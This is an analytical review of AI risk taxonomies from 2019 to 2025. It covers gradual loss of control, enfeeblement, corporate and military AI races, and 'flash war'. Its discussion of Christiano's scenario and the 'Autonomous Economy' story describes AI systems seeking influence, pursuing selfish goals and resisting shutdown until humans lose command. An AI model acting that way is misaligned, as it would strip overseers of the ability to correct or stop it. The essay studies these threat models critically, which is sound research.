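# Enfeeblement, competitive pressure and accountability gaps in the AI risk taxonomies of 2023 and 2024

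## Slow failure before 2023: the ideas the risk overviews inherited

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms AI could cause into categories. Developers can use one to review a design, regulators to clarify loose legal terms such as "harm", and auditors to decide what to examine. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts the number of such taxonomies in the dozens. Several published in 2023 and 2024 deal with catastrophes, including slow failure, in which people lose control over their future step by step, with no single decisive event. At its worst, slow failure ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Different authors put it under different headings, including AI races, enfeeblement, diffusion of responsibility and loss of control. Much of the reasoning under those headings had already appeared between 2019 and 2021 in two blog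 posts, a short policy article and a long research agenda.

Slow failure is hard to place in a taxonomy because the usual sorting questions have no good answer for it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) collected existing taxonomies and re-sorted their contents; the version of March 2026 holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It codes risks by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was expected, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Suppose a company hands one decision after another to AI systems because its rivals do the same, until nobody there could take the decisions back. Responsibility is hard to assign because managers made each choice and software carried it out. The question about expected outcomes is also hard to answer, since people intended each step but not the result. The failure happened after deployment, but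 too gradually to date to a particular day.

Slattery and colleagues attributed 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems, 38 per cent to humans and 21 per cent to "other", the option for awkward cases. "Other" also includes risks whose causes were unclear in the original documents, so the 21 per cent is not a count of slow failures. A second scheme in the repository sorts risks by the kind of harm, and parts of the company's story would fall under three different headings. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is under human-computer interaction, "competitive dynamics" is under socioeconomic harm, and "multi-agent risks", which only 7 per cent of the documents cover, is under system safety. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) deliberately allows categories to overlap because AI risks are so interconnected. This helps assessors look for hazards, but it is less helpful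 for deciding which cause to remove.

Three terms recur in nearly every account. Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system. Misalignment means an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what its developers and users intend. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage an actor suffers, or fears, if it is more cautious than its rivals. The early writers differ mostly over how much they attribute slow failure to misalignment and how much to competitive pressure.

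### Measurable proxies and influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) wanted to replace the stock image of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. Both parts of his alternative describe what follows if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The misalignment takes a different form in each part.

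The first half distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows success. Christiano listed other such pairs, including reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources. Machine learning makes the measurable goal in each pair much easier to pursue, because developers can use it to search an enormous number of strategies. Institutions also already lean towards what they can measure.

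The damage comes through proxies, the measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Companies pursue profit as a proxy for value to consumers, and eventually the surest way to increase profit is to manipulate consumers and capture regulators. Police forces try to reduce complaints and eventually do so by suppressing them. For a while people notice these problems and fix the proxies. As the system grows more complex, the fixes become too hard for people to reason out, so they use trial and error for those too, which again favours something easy to measure. Christiano thought there might be no single point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would actually be getting richer for a time, and any state that slowed the process would fall behind economically and militarily.

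This half assumes AI systems that competently pursue measurable targets that differ from what people wanted. It doesn't require the systems to have aims of their own. This half is also hard to test. Christiano granted that the early stages would resemble corporate lobbying, and that informed people would be unsure whether the state of affairs was good or bad. He offered no measurement that would settle the matter.

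The second half assumes more. Training searches through many policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy aimed at expanding its own influence will also score well, because systems that perform well are trusted with more. The score alone cannot distinguish it from a policy that just does the task. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such policies. He saw a reason to expect many of them, since influence is useful for very different goals while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training modifies successful policies gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to work. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

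In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful at first. Operators would catch the small failures, which might prevent the medium-sized ones that could have served as a warning. Eventually society would depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could set off such a cascade. Only the build-up counts as slow failure, because the collapse itself is abrupt. Christiano also described a quieter variant, in which leaders keep nominal authority over automated armies and bureaucracies but one day find that an order has no effect.

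### Harm without misuse or malfunction

Five weeks before Christiano's post of 17 March 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described a kind of harm that requires no misalignment. The prevailing division of AI risks at the time was between misuse, in which someone applies AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which covers harm that arises from the incentives and circumstances a technology creates, without anyone misusing the technology or anything malfunctioning.

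Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent reading of the war's origins, this helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, even though the trains ran exactly as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. They also offered a rough test, which treats a risk as structural if it would have stayed about the same had one person been less malicious or one engineer more careful. For such a risk, it makes more sense to ask what made the situation so dangerous than what triggered the harm.

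The influence runs in both directions. AI can change the structure. For instance, if better data processing let one state track another's missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded government could feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. Structure can also shape what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example was a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian early in 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed that better engineers might have helped, but said the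 pressure would have remained. Regulation and liability law can reduce such pressure within a country, but no authority exists to impose the equivalent between countries.

The Uber case is their best evidence, but it also shows where the concept is unclear. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, remarked that "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. At Uber, however, identifiable people had turned off a brake. A structural cause can thus exist without an accountability gap, which is a harm for which nobody can in practice hold any person or organisation to account. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) adds that anyone who defines structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important must accept vague boundaries.

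Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples are war, monopoly, displaced workers and lost privacy; they were not writing about humanity losing control. Later authors could still take from them a form of explanation in which competent and well-meaning people produce a bad outcome because each responds sensibly to the others.

### From one system to many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) brought this kind of explanation into technical AI research. They divided delegation into four arrangements, based on whether there are one or several human parties and one or several AI systems. An organisation can count as one party if it is united enough. They observed that technical safety research had until then dealt mainly with the simplest arrangement, one party and one system.

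Critch and Krueger argued that this arrangement would not last. Once someone had a powerful system that worked, outsiders would want a share of control, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and other laboratories to build their own. They called this the multiplicity thesis. They left open whether people would cope with the result. One reason for optimism is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. But the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, caused by trading algorithms that competing parties were running on the same market, supports a more pessimistic view.

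Many systems together can therefore be dangerous even when no single one is. Critch and Krueger defined *prepotent* AI as a system or collection of systems that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. In one example, a first group runs an AI system that lacks a key ability, a second group publishes an algorithm that supplies it, and the first group's system acquires the algorithm, creating a dangerous combination that neither group built. Critch and Krueger also gave "misaligned" their own definition. They called a prepotent system misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment, whatever its developers intended, so the term can apply to a whole economy.

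Behind these direct dangers they placed a second tier of "hazardous social conditions". These are risk factors, conditions that make harms more likely or more severe without being harms themselves, and three of them became standard headings in the later overviews:

- An AI race is rivalry in which states or companies build and deploy AI faster than each thinks safe. Critch and Krueger expected rival teams to move resources away from safety even when they understood the danger.
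- Economic displacement leads towards an automated economy, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions. If autonomous corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, humanity would lose what the two authors called its "trade leverage". Labour leverage is the part of this that rests on work, the influence people have because firms and governments need it.
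- Enfeeblement is the loss of human skill, knowledge and capacity for self-government through dependence on AI. Critch and Krueger wrote more simply of people becoming physically or mentally weaker, and worried that a weakened generation would mismanage the dangerous technologies it inherited.

Critch and Krueger's tiers already overlap. They listed economic displacement as a background condition, but said that a self-sustaining machine economy would itself be a case of uncoordinated, prepotent AI, which belongs in the first tier. For enfeeblement, they proposed tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory, but admitted that most existing research on technology and health was observational, so it could not easily show causation. They did not claim that any of these scenarios was likely, or estimate their probabilities.

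Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, extended the argument with the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than keeping just one member away from the restaurant. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, put it in terms of markets, arguing that roles such as producer and consumer, or the presence of monopolies and unions, explain the outcome better than the conduct of particular firms does.

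Critch argued that a control loop makes such a process robust. In his main story, the "production web" of automated companies, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Firms that automate slowly fall behind, so it hardly matters whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. The resulting disaster can be explained by the combined behaviour of many agents or by the pressure that gradually excluded people. Critch considered both explanations correct and drew a remedy from each. The first was to give AI systems and companies strong preferences against marginalising humans, and the second was to weaken competition and make business more cooperative. He thought both remedies were arguably necessary, and left the question of how much competitive pressure would be tolerable to further work.

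Misalignment is still part of the explanation in Critch's story, since the companies end up with opaque objectives that training produced, but it is no longer the whole explanation. Critch also thought competition could help. He cited policy research on industries in which rivalry had raised safety standards, and he endorsed a proposal for market-like competition among regulators as a process that could protect society. He credited Zwetsloot and Dafoe with a similar outlook, though he thought they had paid too little attention to the loops that keep a bad process going. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats his concept and one form of structural risk as essentially the same idea. The difference in emphasis still matters in practice, because someone who has identified the loop knows where to intervene.

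### Where each work puts slow failure, 2019 to 2025

- February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe supply the category of structural risk, without applying it to loss of control.
- March 2019: Christiano puts it under failed alignment, chiefly in the half about measurable proxies.
- June 2020: Critch and Krueger divide it between uncoordinated development and hazardous social conditions.
- March 2021: Critch puts it in processes that persist whichever agents carry them out.
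- March 2023: Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, puts it under evolutionary selection among AI systems.
- June 2023: Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA*, put it under diffusion of responsibility, meaning harm from AI built or used by many parties, none of whom is uniquely accountable.
- June 2023: Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, put it under AI races, together with the automated economy and enfeeblement.
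- January 2024: Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, puts it under accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings collapse.
- May 2024 and January 2025: the international AI safety reports, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, put it under loss of control. The 2025 report separates active loss of control, where AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight though the systems do not resist.
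- January 2025: Jan Kulveit and colleagues make it a subject of its own in *Gradual Disempowerment*, their name for the erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

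## Competition between companies, the automated economy and enfeeblement

Critch had described competitive pressure as the loop that keeps automation going. Two years later, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) made that pressure one of four main sources of danger and placed enfeeblement under it. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. They usually wrote for AI researchers, but they wrote this paper for a wide audience, using stories and a simplified style, so some steps in the argument get only a sentence or two.

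### Four sources of risk

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | Environmental or structural |
| Organisational risks | Complex systems and weak safety practices lead to accidents | Accidental |
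| Rogue AIs | People cannot control systems more intelligent than they are | Internal |

The four causes come from an older classification. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems by when they became dangerous and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the environment or the system's self-modification. By "environment" he meant rare accidents, such as an AI recovered from an alien radio signal or a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping a system friendly. He mentions competition between humans and machines only in his conclusion, where he counts technological unemployment as a mild danger.

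Slattery and colleagues, who started from the same classification, took the environmental category to cover risks without an intentional actor. That definition doesn't fit an AI race very well either, since a chief executive who replaces a department with software does so intentionally. Hendrycks and colleagues added the word "structural", by which they meant something close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of harm that comes from incentives.

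Enfeeblement had not always belonged under competition. A year earlier Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, listed it separately as one of eight speculative hazards, alongside weaponisation, deception and power-seeking. They treated competition elsewhere, as one of the background factors that lead teams to cut corners. The 2023 paper joined the two, so that enfeeblement became the last stage of a corporate race. (The same part of the paper covers a military race and natural selection among AI systems.)

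Attributing enfeeblement to competition gave governments a cause they could act on, but it also obscured the fact that enfeeblement can happen without competition. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that people may give up functions to AI "out of convenience", and a monopoly or a government without rivals could do the same.

Later works put the argument about competition between companies in different categories. Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, kept the four sources of risk, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he co-wrote, puts much the same argument under loss of control.

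### The "Autonomous Economy" story

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated the slow route with a short story. People begin by letting AI systems draft their emails. The systems do this well, so people give them more work and supervise them less. Companies that automate whole departments gain an advantage, and their rivals copy them. The AI systems increasingly deal with one another, business speeds up, and people who can no longer follow it hand over more decisions.

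Eventually people have little reason to learn anything, and they lose the ability to look after and govern themselves. AI companions replace friends, so social skills fade too. Some people come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, which rules out switching some of them off. Competition has favoured systems with selfish traits, and in the end these systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing.

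In this story, the selfish systems cause the catastrophe, and enfeeblement explains why nobody can stop them. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the three authors call eroded control and enfeeblement an existential risk in their own right. This fits their definition, which includes permanent dystopias as well as extinction. Whether a comfortable population that cannot govern itself has suffered an existential catastrophe is partly a question of values. The paper's one-sentence answer is that such a humanity would not be flourishing or in effective control.

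### The corporate argument, link by link

Without the selfish systems, the story still contains an argument that doesn't require any AI system to seek power. In this argument, companies that automate outcompete the rest, and others follow. They hand decisions to AI along with the work, and the pace becomes too fast for people to keep up. People then stop learning, and their dependence on AI becomes irreversible.

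**Companies that automate would outcompete those that don't.** A system that could do everything a person can do would also work around the clock, run in many copies and process information faster. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a company that kept its human staff to a clothing maker using hand looms to compete with industrial ones. The comparison assumes that AI does the work well and that a person working alongside it adds nothing. Their evidence for the second assumption is chess, a convenient example because it has fixed rules and a clear winner. Teams of humans and computers used to beat computers alone at chess but arguably no longer have any advantage.

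People also want a human to do some kinds of work. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose book *Human Compatible* the paper cites on enfeeblement, told Maciej Chojnowski in a 2019 interview that most people would end up in such work, as therapists, tutors, companions and carers. If he is right, the first link holds for much but not all of the economy.

**Others follow.** This link requires that slower companies lose out and that no law, agreement or customer preference protects them. Hendrycks and colleagues said the AI race was in no one's best interest. If so, companies would all prefer to slow down together and would need only a way to trust one another. But Hendrycks and colleagues also noted that some people may gain from economic activity that harms others. In that case, the owners of a winning company would not want to slow down, and someone outside the industry would have to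 make them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that non-coercive competition has historically been a major force for human progress, but it also describes people voluntarily handing influence to more competent AI systems until humans have little control left. Each handover could be an improvement, which would make it hard to tell when to stop.

**Decisions pass to AI along with the work.** A company could let AI draft its contracts and still have people decide which ones to sign. Hendrycks and colleagues passed over this distinction quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives more of a reason, arguing that managers who decide without AI will fall behind those who use it, and that AI-run operations move at a pace only more AI can match. Handing over work therefore leads to handing over decisions only if human review does a company more harm than good. That seems likely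 for thousands of small purchases but is much less likely for a merger, where a week's delay does little harm compared with a bad decision.

Owners and boards would also keep the legal power to overrule the system, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why this might not help much. Even if an organisation is legally entitled and technically able to turn a system off, doing so becomes harder and more disruptive when nothing else can do the work.

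The pace becomes too fast for people because AI systems respond to each other faster than people can and because automated research speeds up AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, and concluded that decades of progress might take a few months. Multiplying copies by speed leaves out the time research spends waiting for things like experiments and new chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* repeats the figures but adds a more modest case, in which a tenfold overall speed-up fits a decade of AI development into a year.

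AI would speed up some activities more than others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that AI could outpace society's capacity to adapt. One of its examples is that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people still have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. An automated economy would probably be uneven in the same way. People might lose track of financial trading very quickly and still have months to check the plans for a bridge.

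**People stop learning.** If AI does nearly everything better, people "might have few incentives to gain knowledge and cultivate skills", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it. This is the weakest step in the argument. It gets one sentence in the main argument, with a reference to Russell's book and a comparison to the film *WALL-E*. CAIS's short summary of the paper leaves it out and goes straight from automation to enfeeblement.

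The link between an automated economy and enfeeblement depends on the assumption that people learn mainly because they are rewarded for it at work, but people still study chess although computers play it far better. The other assumption is that almost everyone would stop learning. Most people today couldn't run a power station, and this is not a problem because some people can. A government worried about losing this knowledge could pay a few thousand engineers to maintain it.

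Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a better version of this link in the 2022 paper, pointing out that displaced workers might find it hard to re-enter an industry once AI had automated parts of it. People may be eager to learn but have nowhere to practise. A student can read about power stations for years and still be unable to run one, and an automated power station has no junior posts where the student could practise.

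Two more recent papers discuss models of how such a decline might happen. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) appraises a model based on the fact that a doctor working through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds slightly to medical knowledge. AI provides the answer for the patient without adding to that shared knowledge. In the model, people then make less effort, and the shared knowledge deteriorates, as does the AI that draws on it. But collapse follows only if people cut their effort sharply once AI has met their immediate needs.

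*The enrichment paradox* (2026) assumes that learning takes practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. In its model, human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses. Having people do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves most of their capability. These results come from equations, not from observing people. If they are roughly right, society could prevent most of this loss fairly cheaply, although a company facing strong rivals would be reluctant to bear the extra cost alone.

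**Dependence becomes irreversible.** Hendrycks and colleagues gave several reasons why people might be unable to switch AI off. It might be running the energy grid, or have practical knowledge that nobody else has. Its users might resist, as people resist attempts to shut down illegal websites. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost.

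The power grid is also a counterexample. People cannot give up electricity, but they have not lost control of it, because engineers understand the grid and can repair or replace it piece by piece. Irreversible dependence becomes loss of control only if people no longer understand what they depend on, or if the system resists them. If the system does not resist, this last step in the argument depends on the claim that people will stop learning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the useful point that delegation has to be reversible in practice, and suggests keeping it reversible through fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions.

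### What enfeeblement means

Russell himself gave a stronger reason to expect the loss to be permanent. He told Chojnowski that more than 100 billion people have lived, and that together they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching. Until now, civilisation could continue only if each new generation learned what earlier ones knew. Books store knowledge but do nothing until somebody reads them, whereas machines can both store it and use it to run things. Russell thought that once people have no practical reason to teach the next generation, the process would be very hard to reverse.

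Today's engineers could keep all their skills until they retire, and those skills would still be lost if nobody replaced them. After that, only the machines could teach them. Russell did not think this was inevitable. He discussed the economist John Maynard Keynes's hope that people freed from work would cultivate "the art of life itself", and agreed that a culture of learning for its own sake was possible, but he did not think it was necessarily the most likely result of current trends.

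Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 definition of enfeeblement includes the loss of self-government as well as the loss of know-how. People who don't understand how their food and energy systems and their courts work could still hold elections, but they would have trouble judging whether a policy was good or whether officials had carried it out.

Other authors use the word for somewhat different losses. Critch and Krueger had included physical weakness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) starts with individuals who leave their finances, careers and relationships to AI and become unable to recognise bad advice. That can happen within one person's lifetime, so researchers could test for it much sooner than for Russell's break between generations. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) broadens the idea to include the capacity to find out what matters, commit to it and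 coordinate with others on it. A society could lose that capacity even if its machines worked perfectly and its engineers fully understood them.

### Unemployment, dependence on owners, and enfeeblement

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss three outcomes of the automated economy, starting with mass unemployment, then dependence on the owners of AI, and then enfeeblement. These outcomes are separate because people lose their wages in the first, their power relative to other people in the second, and their ability to run things at all in the third.

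Suppose AI has replaced nearly all workers, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. Nobody is poor, so the worst effect of unemployment is gone. But citizens still depend on the companies and the government to keep paying. They can't threaten to strike, because nobody needs their work. If the companies were publicly owned, citizens would depend entirely on the state.

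Enfeeblement could follow even if society provides for everyone who has lost their job, because none of these arrangements gives people a reason to learn how the machines work or a job in which to practise. The income might even make things worse, since people who need to earn a living have a motive to acquire some skill.

The outcomes can also occur separately. If a small group owned all the AI systems and understood them well, most people would be powerless, but some humans would still be in control. Enfeeblement in Russell's sense would eventually affect the owners too.

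Enfeeblement could also happen with full employment, so employment figures are a poor guide to whether it is under way. Russell's therapists, tutors and carers would have wages and good reason to become skilled at dealing with people. That might protect the human relationships that fade away in the "Autonomous Economy" story, but it would not preserve the knowledge of how to run a power grid, which is the kind of knowledge Russell warned about losing.

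### Disasters with and without competition

Most of the paper's evidence on companies supports the narrower claim that competition makes them careless about safety. Some of this evidence comes from the AI industry. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said, "A race starts today." Another Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later.

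Hendrycks and colleagues also described three older disasters that they linked to competition. Later in the paper, they described disasters that happened with little competition, to show that organisations can fail for internal reasons. The table includes both groups and follows the paper's account of each case.

| Disaster | Competitive pressure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | Imports were taking a growing share of the American car market | Ford designed and produced the car on a 25-month schedule, with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions |
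| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient aircraft quickly to compete with Airbus | Inadequate testing of new flight software and inadequate pilot training led to two crashes and 346 deaths |
| Bhopal, 1984 | The pesticide plant's profitability was falling | The company neglected maintenance and training, and a gas leak killed thousands |
| Challenger, 1986 | The space race had largely faded | NASA kept up its pace of launches despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws |
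| Chernobyl, 1986 | The state ran the plant, without international competition | An ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | The state ran the facility, without significant competition | Procedural failure and poor maintenance led to at least 66 deaths |

The first three cases show that companies under pressure sometimes sell or operate dangerous things. They can't show how often this happens, because the selection includes only disasters and leaves out competitive companies that stayed safe. Bhopal is also a weak example of a race, because a company losing money may cut maintenance whether or not a rival is catching up.

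The disasters that happened under competition and those that happened without it had similar causes. Poor training contributed at Boeing, Bhopal and Chernobyl, and poor maintenance at Bhopal and Sverdlovsk. NASA had no rival in 1986, but it was under pressure to keep to a launch schedule. Competition is therefore one of several pressures that lead organisations to neglect safety, and these cases cannot show how much it adds. Sverdlovsk is an odd choice for the group without competition, since it was a Soviet military facility during the Cold War. Chernobyl still shows that state control does not guarantee safety, which matters for the paper's proposal that governments might eventually need to control general-purpose AI.

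The cases are even less informative about enfeeblement. None of these organisations handed over its decisions to the point where it could no longer take them back. All of the cases were sudden, and people could see that something had gone wrong. A jury found Ford liable, for example. The 737 MAX comes closest to enfeeblement, because pilots had not been properly trained to handle one of its automated systems, but regulators could still ground the aircraft.

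### Is an AI race the most likely cause of catastrophe?

Immediately after describing enfeeblement, Hendrycks and colleagues gave their opinion that if an existential catastrophe happened, the most likely reason would be that people had not worked together to end AI races. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AI races or the other three sources of risk, or offer a method for comparing the four.

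If they meant the slow corporate route, the argument does not support the claim. All six links have to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent, and the figure for the link about learning is probably below 80. These figures are only illustrative, and other routes could lead to the same outcome. Still, a chain this long needs strong evidence at every link to count as the most likely route to catastrophe.

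They may have meant that races contribute to most of the ways a catastrophe could happen. That claim is easier to defend, and the paper's discussion of how risks interact supports it. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on information security, and someone with bad intentions might then get hold of its AI system. Racing also leaves less time to work out how to control more capable systems.

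But on this reading a race is a risk factor, and the same catastrophe could also be classified under malicious use or rogue AIs. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika had themselves advised against looking for a single root cause in complex systems, and recommended asking how various factors contributed. The paper makes a good case that competition is one of those factors, but not that it is the most important.

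## Military competition and the handover of decisions to machines

Hendrycks and colleagues also described a race between states. Governments could feel much stronger pressure than companies to hand over decisions to machines, because a country that automates too slowly may lose a war rather than customers. The military argument also doesn't require people to stop learning, which is the weakest step in the corporate argument. Officers could know how to run a war and still make decisions too slowly for one fought by machines.

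### How speed favours automation

Faster weapons and large volumes of sensor data leave commanders less time to decide, which gives them more reason to let software decide. Once one side does this, its forces act faster, which leaves the other side less time and gives it a reason to automate too. Hendrycks and colleagues expected this to continue until people could no longer assess the battlefield and had to cede decisions to AI.

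Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence that militaries had begun to delegate came mostly from weapons that find and kill targets without a human. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in virtual dogfights. The same year, a drone operating without human oversight probably hunted down retreating forces in Libya, and in May 2021 Israel used an AI-guided drone swarm in combat. Hendrycks and colleagues worried that such weapons would make wars easier to start, since a government that risks no soldiers faces less opposition at home. Their argument also implies that states will automate because rivals' machines leave them too little time to decide, but they gave no example of a state doing so.

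Short decision times favour automation only if waiting is dangerous. A government that keeps all its nuclear missiles in known silos may fear losing them within half an hour, but one with missile submarines at sea can wait, find out what happened and retaliate the next day. A state can therefore relieve the time pressure on nuclear decisions by buying weapons that would survive an attack. That doesn't help a ship facing incoming missiles or a computer network under attack, where a human response may come too late.

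### Automatic retaliation and "flash war"

In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system that would detect and block cyberattacks without human involvement. It might later have launched counter-attacks the same way. If two states both had systems that retaliated automatically, a false alarm in one would be enough to start a war, because it would trigger a real attack and the other system would respond as designed.

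Hendrycks and colleagues used the term "flash war" for a spiral of automated attacks and counter-attacks too fast for people to stop. The name comes from the 2010 flash crash, which Critch and Krueger had also cited, in which a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes. The crash is good evidence that separate automated systems can turn an ordinary fluctuation into a disaster before anyone understands it. But trades take a fraction of a second, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a war at the speed of the flash crash is most plausible in cyberspace. The market also recovered quickly, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that a flash war could do far more lasting damage.

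Hendrycks and colleagues give the historical example of Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker on 26 September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Petrov correctly judged this to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if he had followed the protocol. This is uncertain, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

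Human control of weapons doesn't always make them safer. Hendrycks and colleagues also described how the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo in October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be on board, talked the captain out of it. Petrov and Arkhipov each had a chance to question a conclusion before anyone acted on it, and automatic retaliation would remove that chance.

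### A sudden war or a lasting loss of command

The paper's "Automated Warfare" story begins with officials asking AI systems for advice. The advice is better than people's, so the officials give the systems more influence. Then a new weapon makes surprise attacks faster, and military leaders reluctantly let AI control more of their retaliation. They would prefer every country to automate less but don't trust their rivals to hold back. Finally, one system falsely detects an attack, and the resulting war ends before anyone works out how it began.

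People lose command gradually, and this slow failure makes a sudden war possible. A false alarm could not start the war if people still had to approve retaliation.

Two states that automated most of their armed forces could lose command of them without ever fighting a war, because whichever state took the decisions back alone would be vulnerable. Leaders would have the authority to overrule the machines but would be afraid to use it. This would last as long as the rivalry did, and would become permanent only if the rivalry never ended, the systems resisted, or people forgot how to command without them. In the last case, the argument about military competition would depend on the claim about lost skills.

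### A 10 per cent risk of extinction against a 99 per cent risk of defeat

Hendrycks and colleagues used hypothetical numbers to explain why rational military leaders might accept such dangers. Leaders might estimate that giving weapons more autonomy meant a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, which could lead to extinction, while holding back meant a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. They might then accept the 10 per cent risk.

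Whether they would depends on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat. Suppose the weapon removes all risk of defeat and loss of control always means extinction. If E is the badness of extinction and D is the badness of defeat, the expected loss is 0.10 × E from developing the weapon and 0.99 × D from refraining. Developing it looks better when extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

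Most people would probably consider extinction much more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War and were prosperous again within a generation. A leader might rate the two about equally if he expected defeat to kill his whole nation and cared about nobody outside it. Leaders could also take the gamble because they underestimate the risk. If they thought the chance of extinction was 1 per cent, they would accept it as long as they considered extinction less than 99 times as bad as defeat.

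This calculation leaves out the rival's choice. The following illustration includes it, using assumptions that go beyond the paper's. Two equally strong states are about to fight a war. If neither has the weapon, or both do, each has a 50 per cent chance of losing. If only one has it, that state cannot lose, and the other has a 99 per cent chance of losing, provided humanity survives. Each state's weapon carries a separate 10 per cent risk of human extinction. Defeat counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of 4.

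| Who develops the weapon | Chance of extinction | Chance that this state is defeated | This state's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Only this state | 10% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Only the rival | 10% | 89% | 1.29 |
| Both states | 19% | 40.5% | 1.17 |

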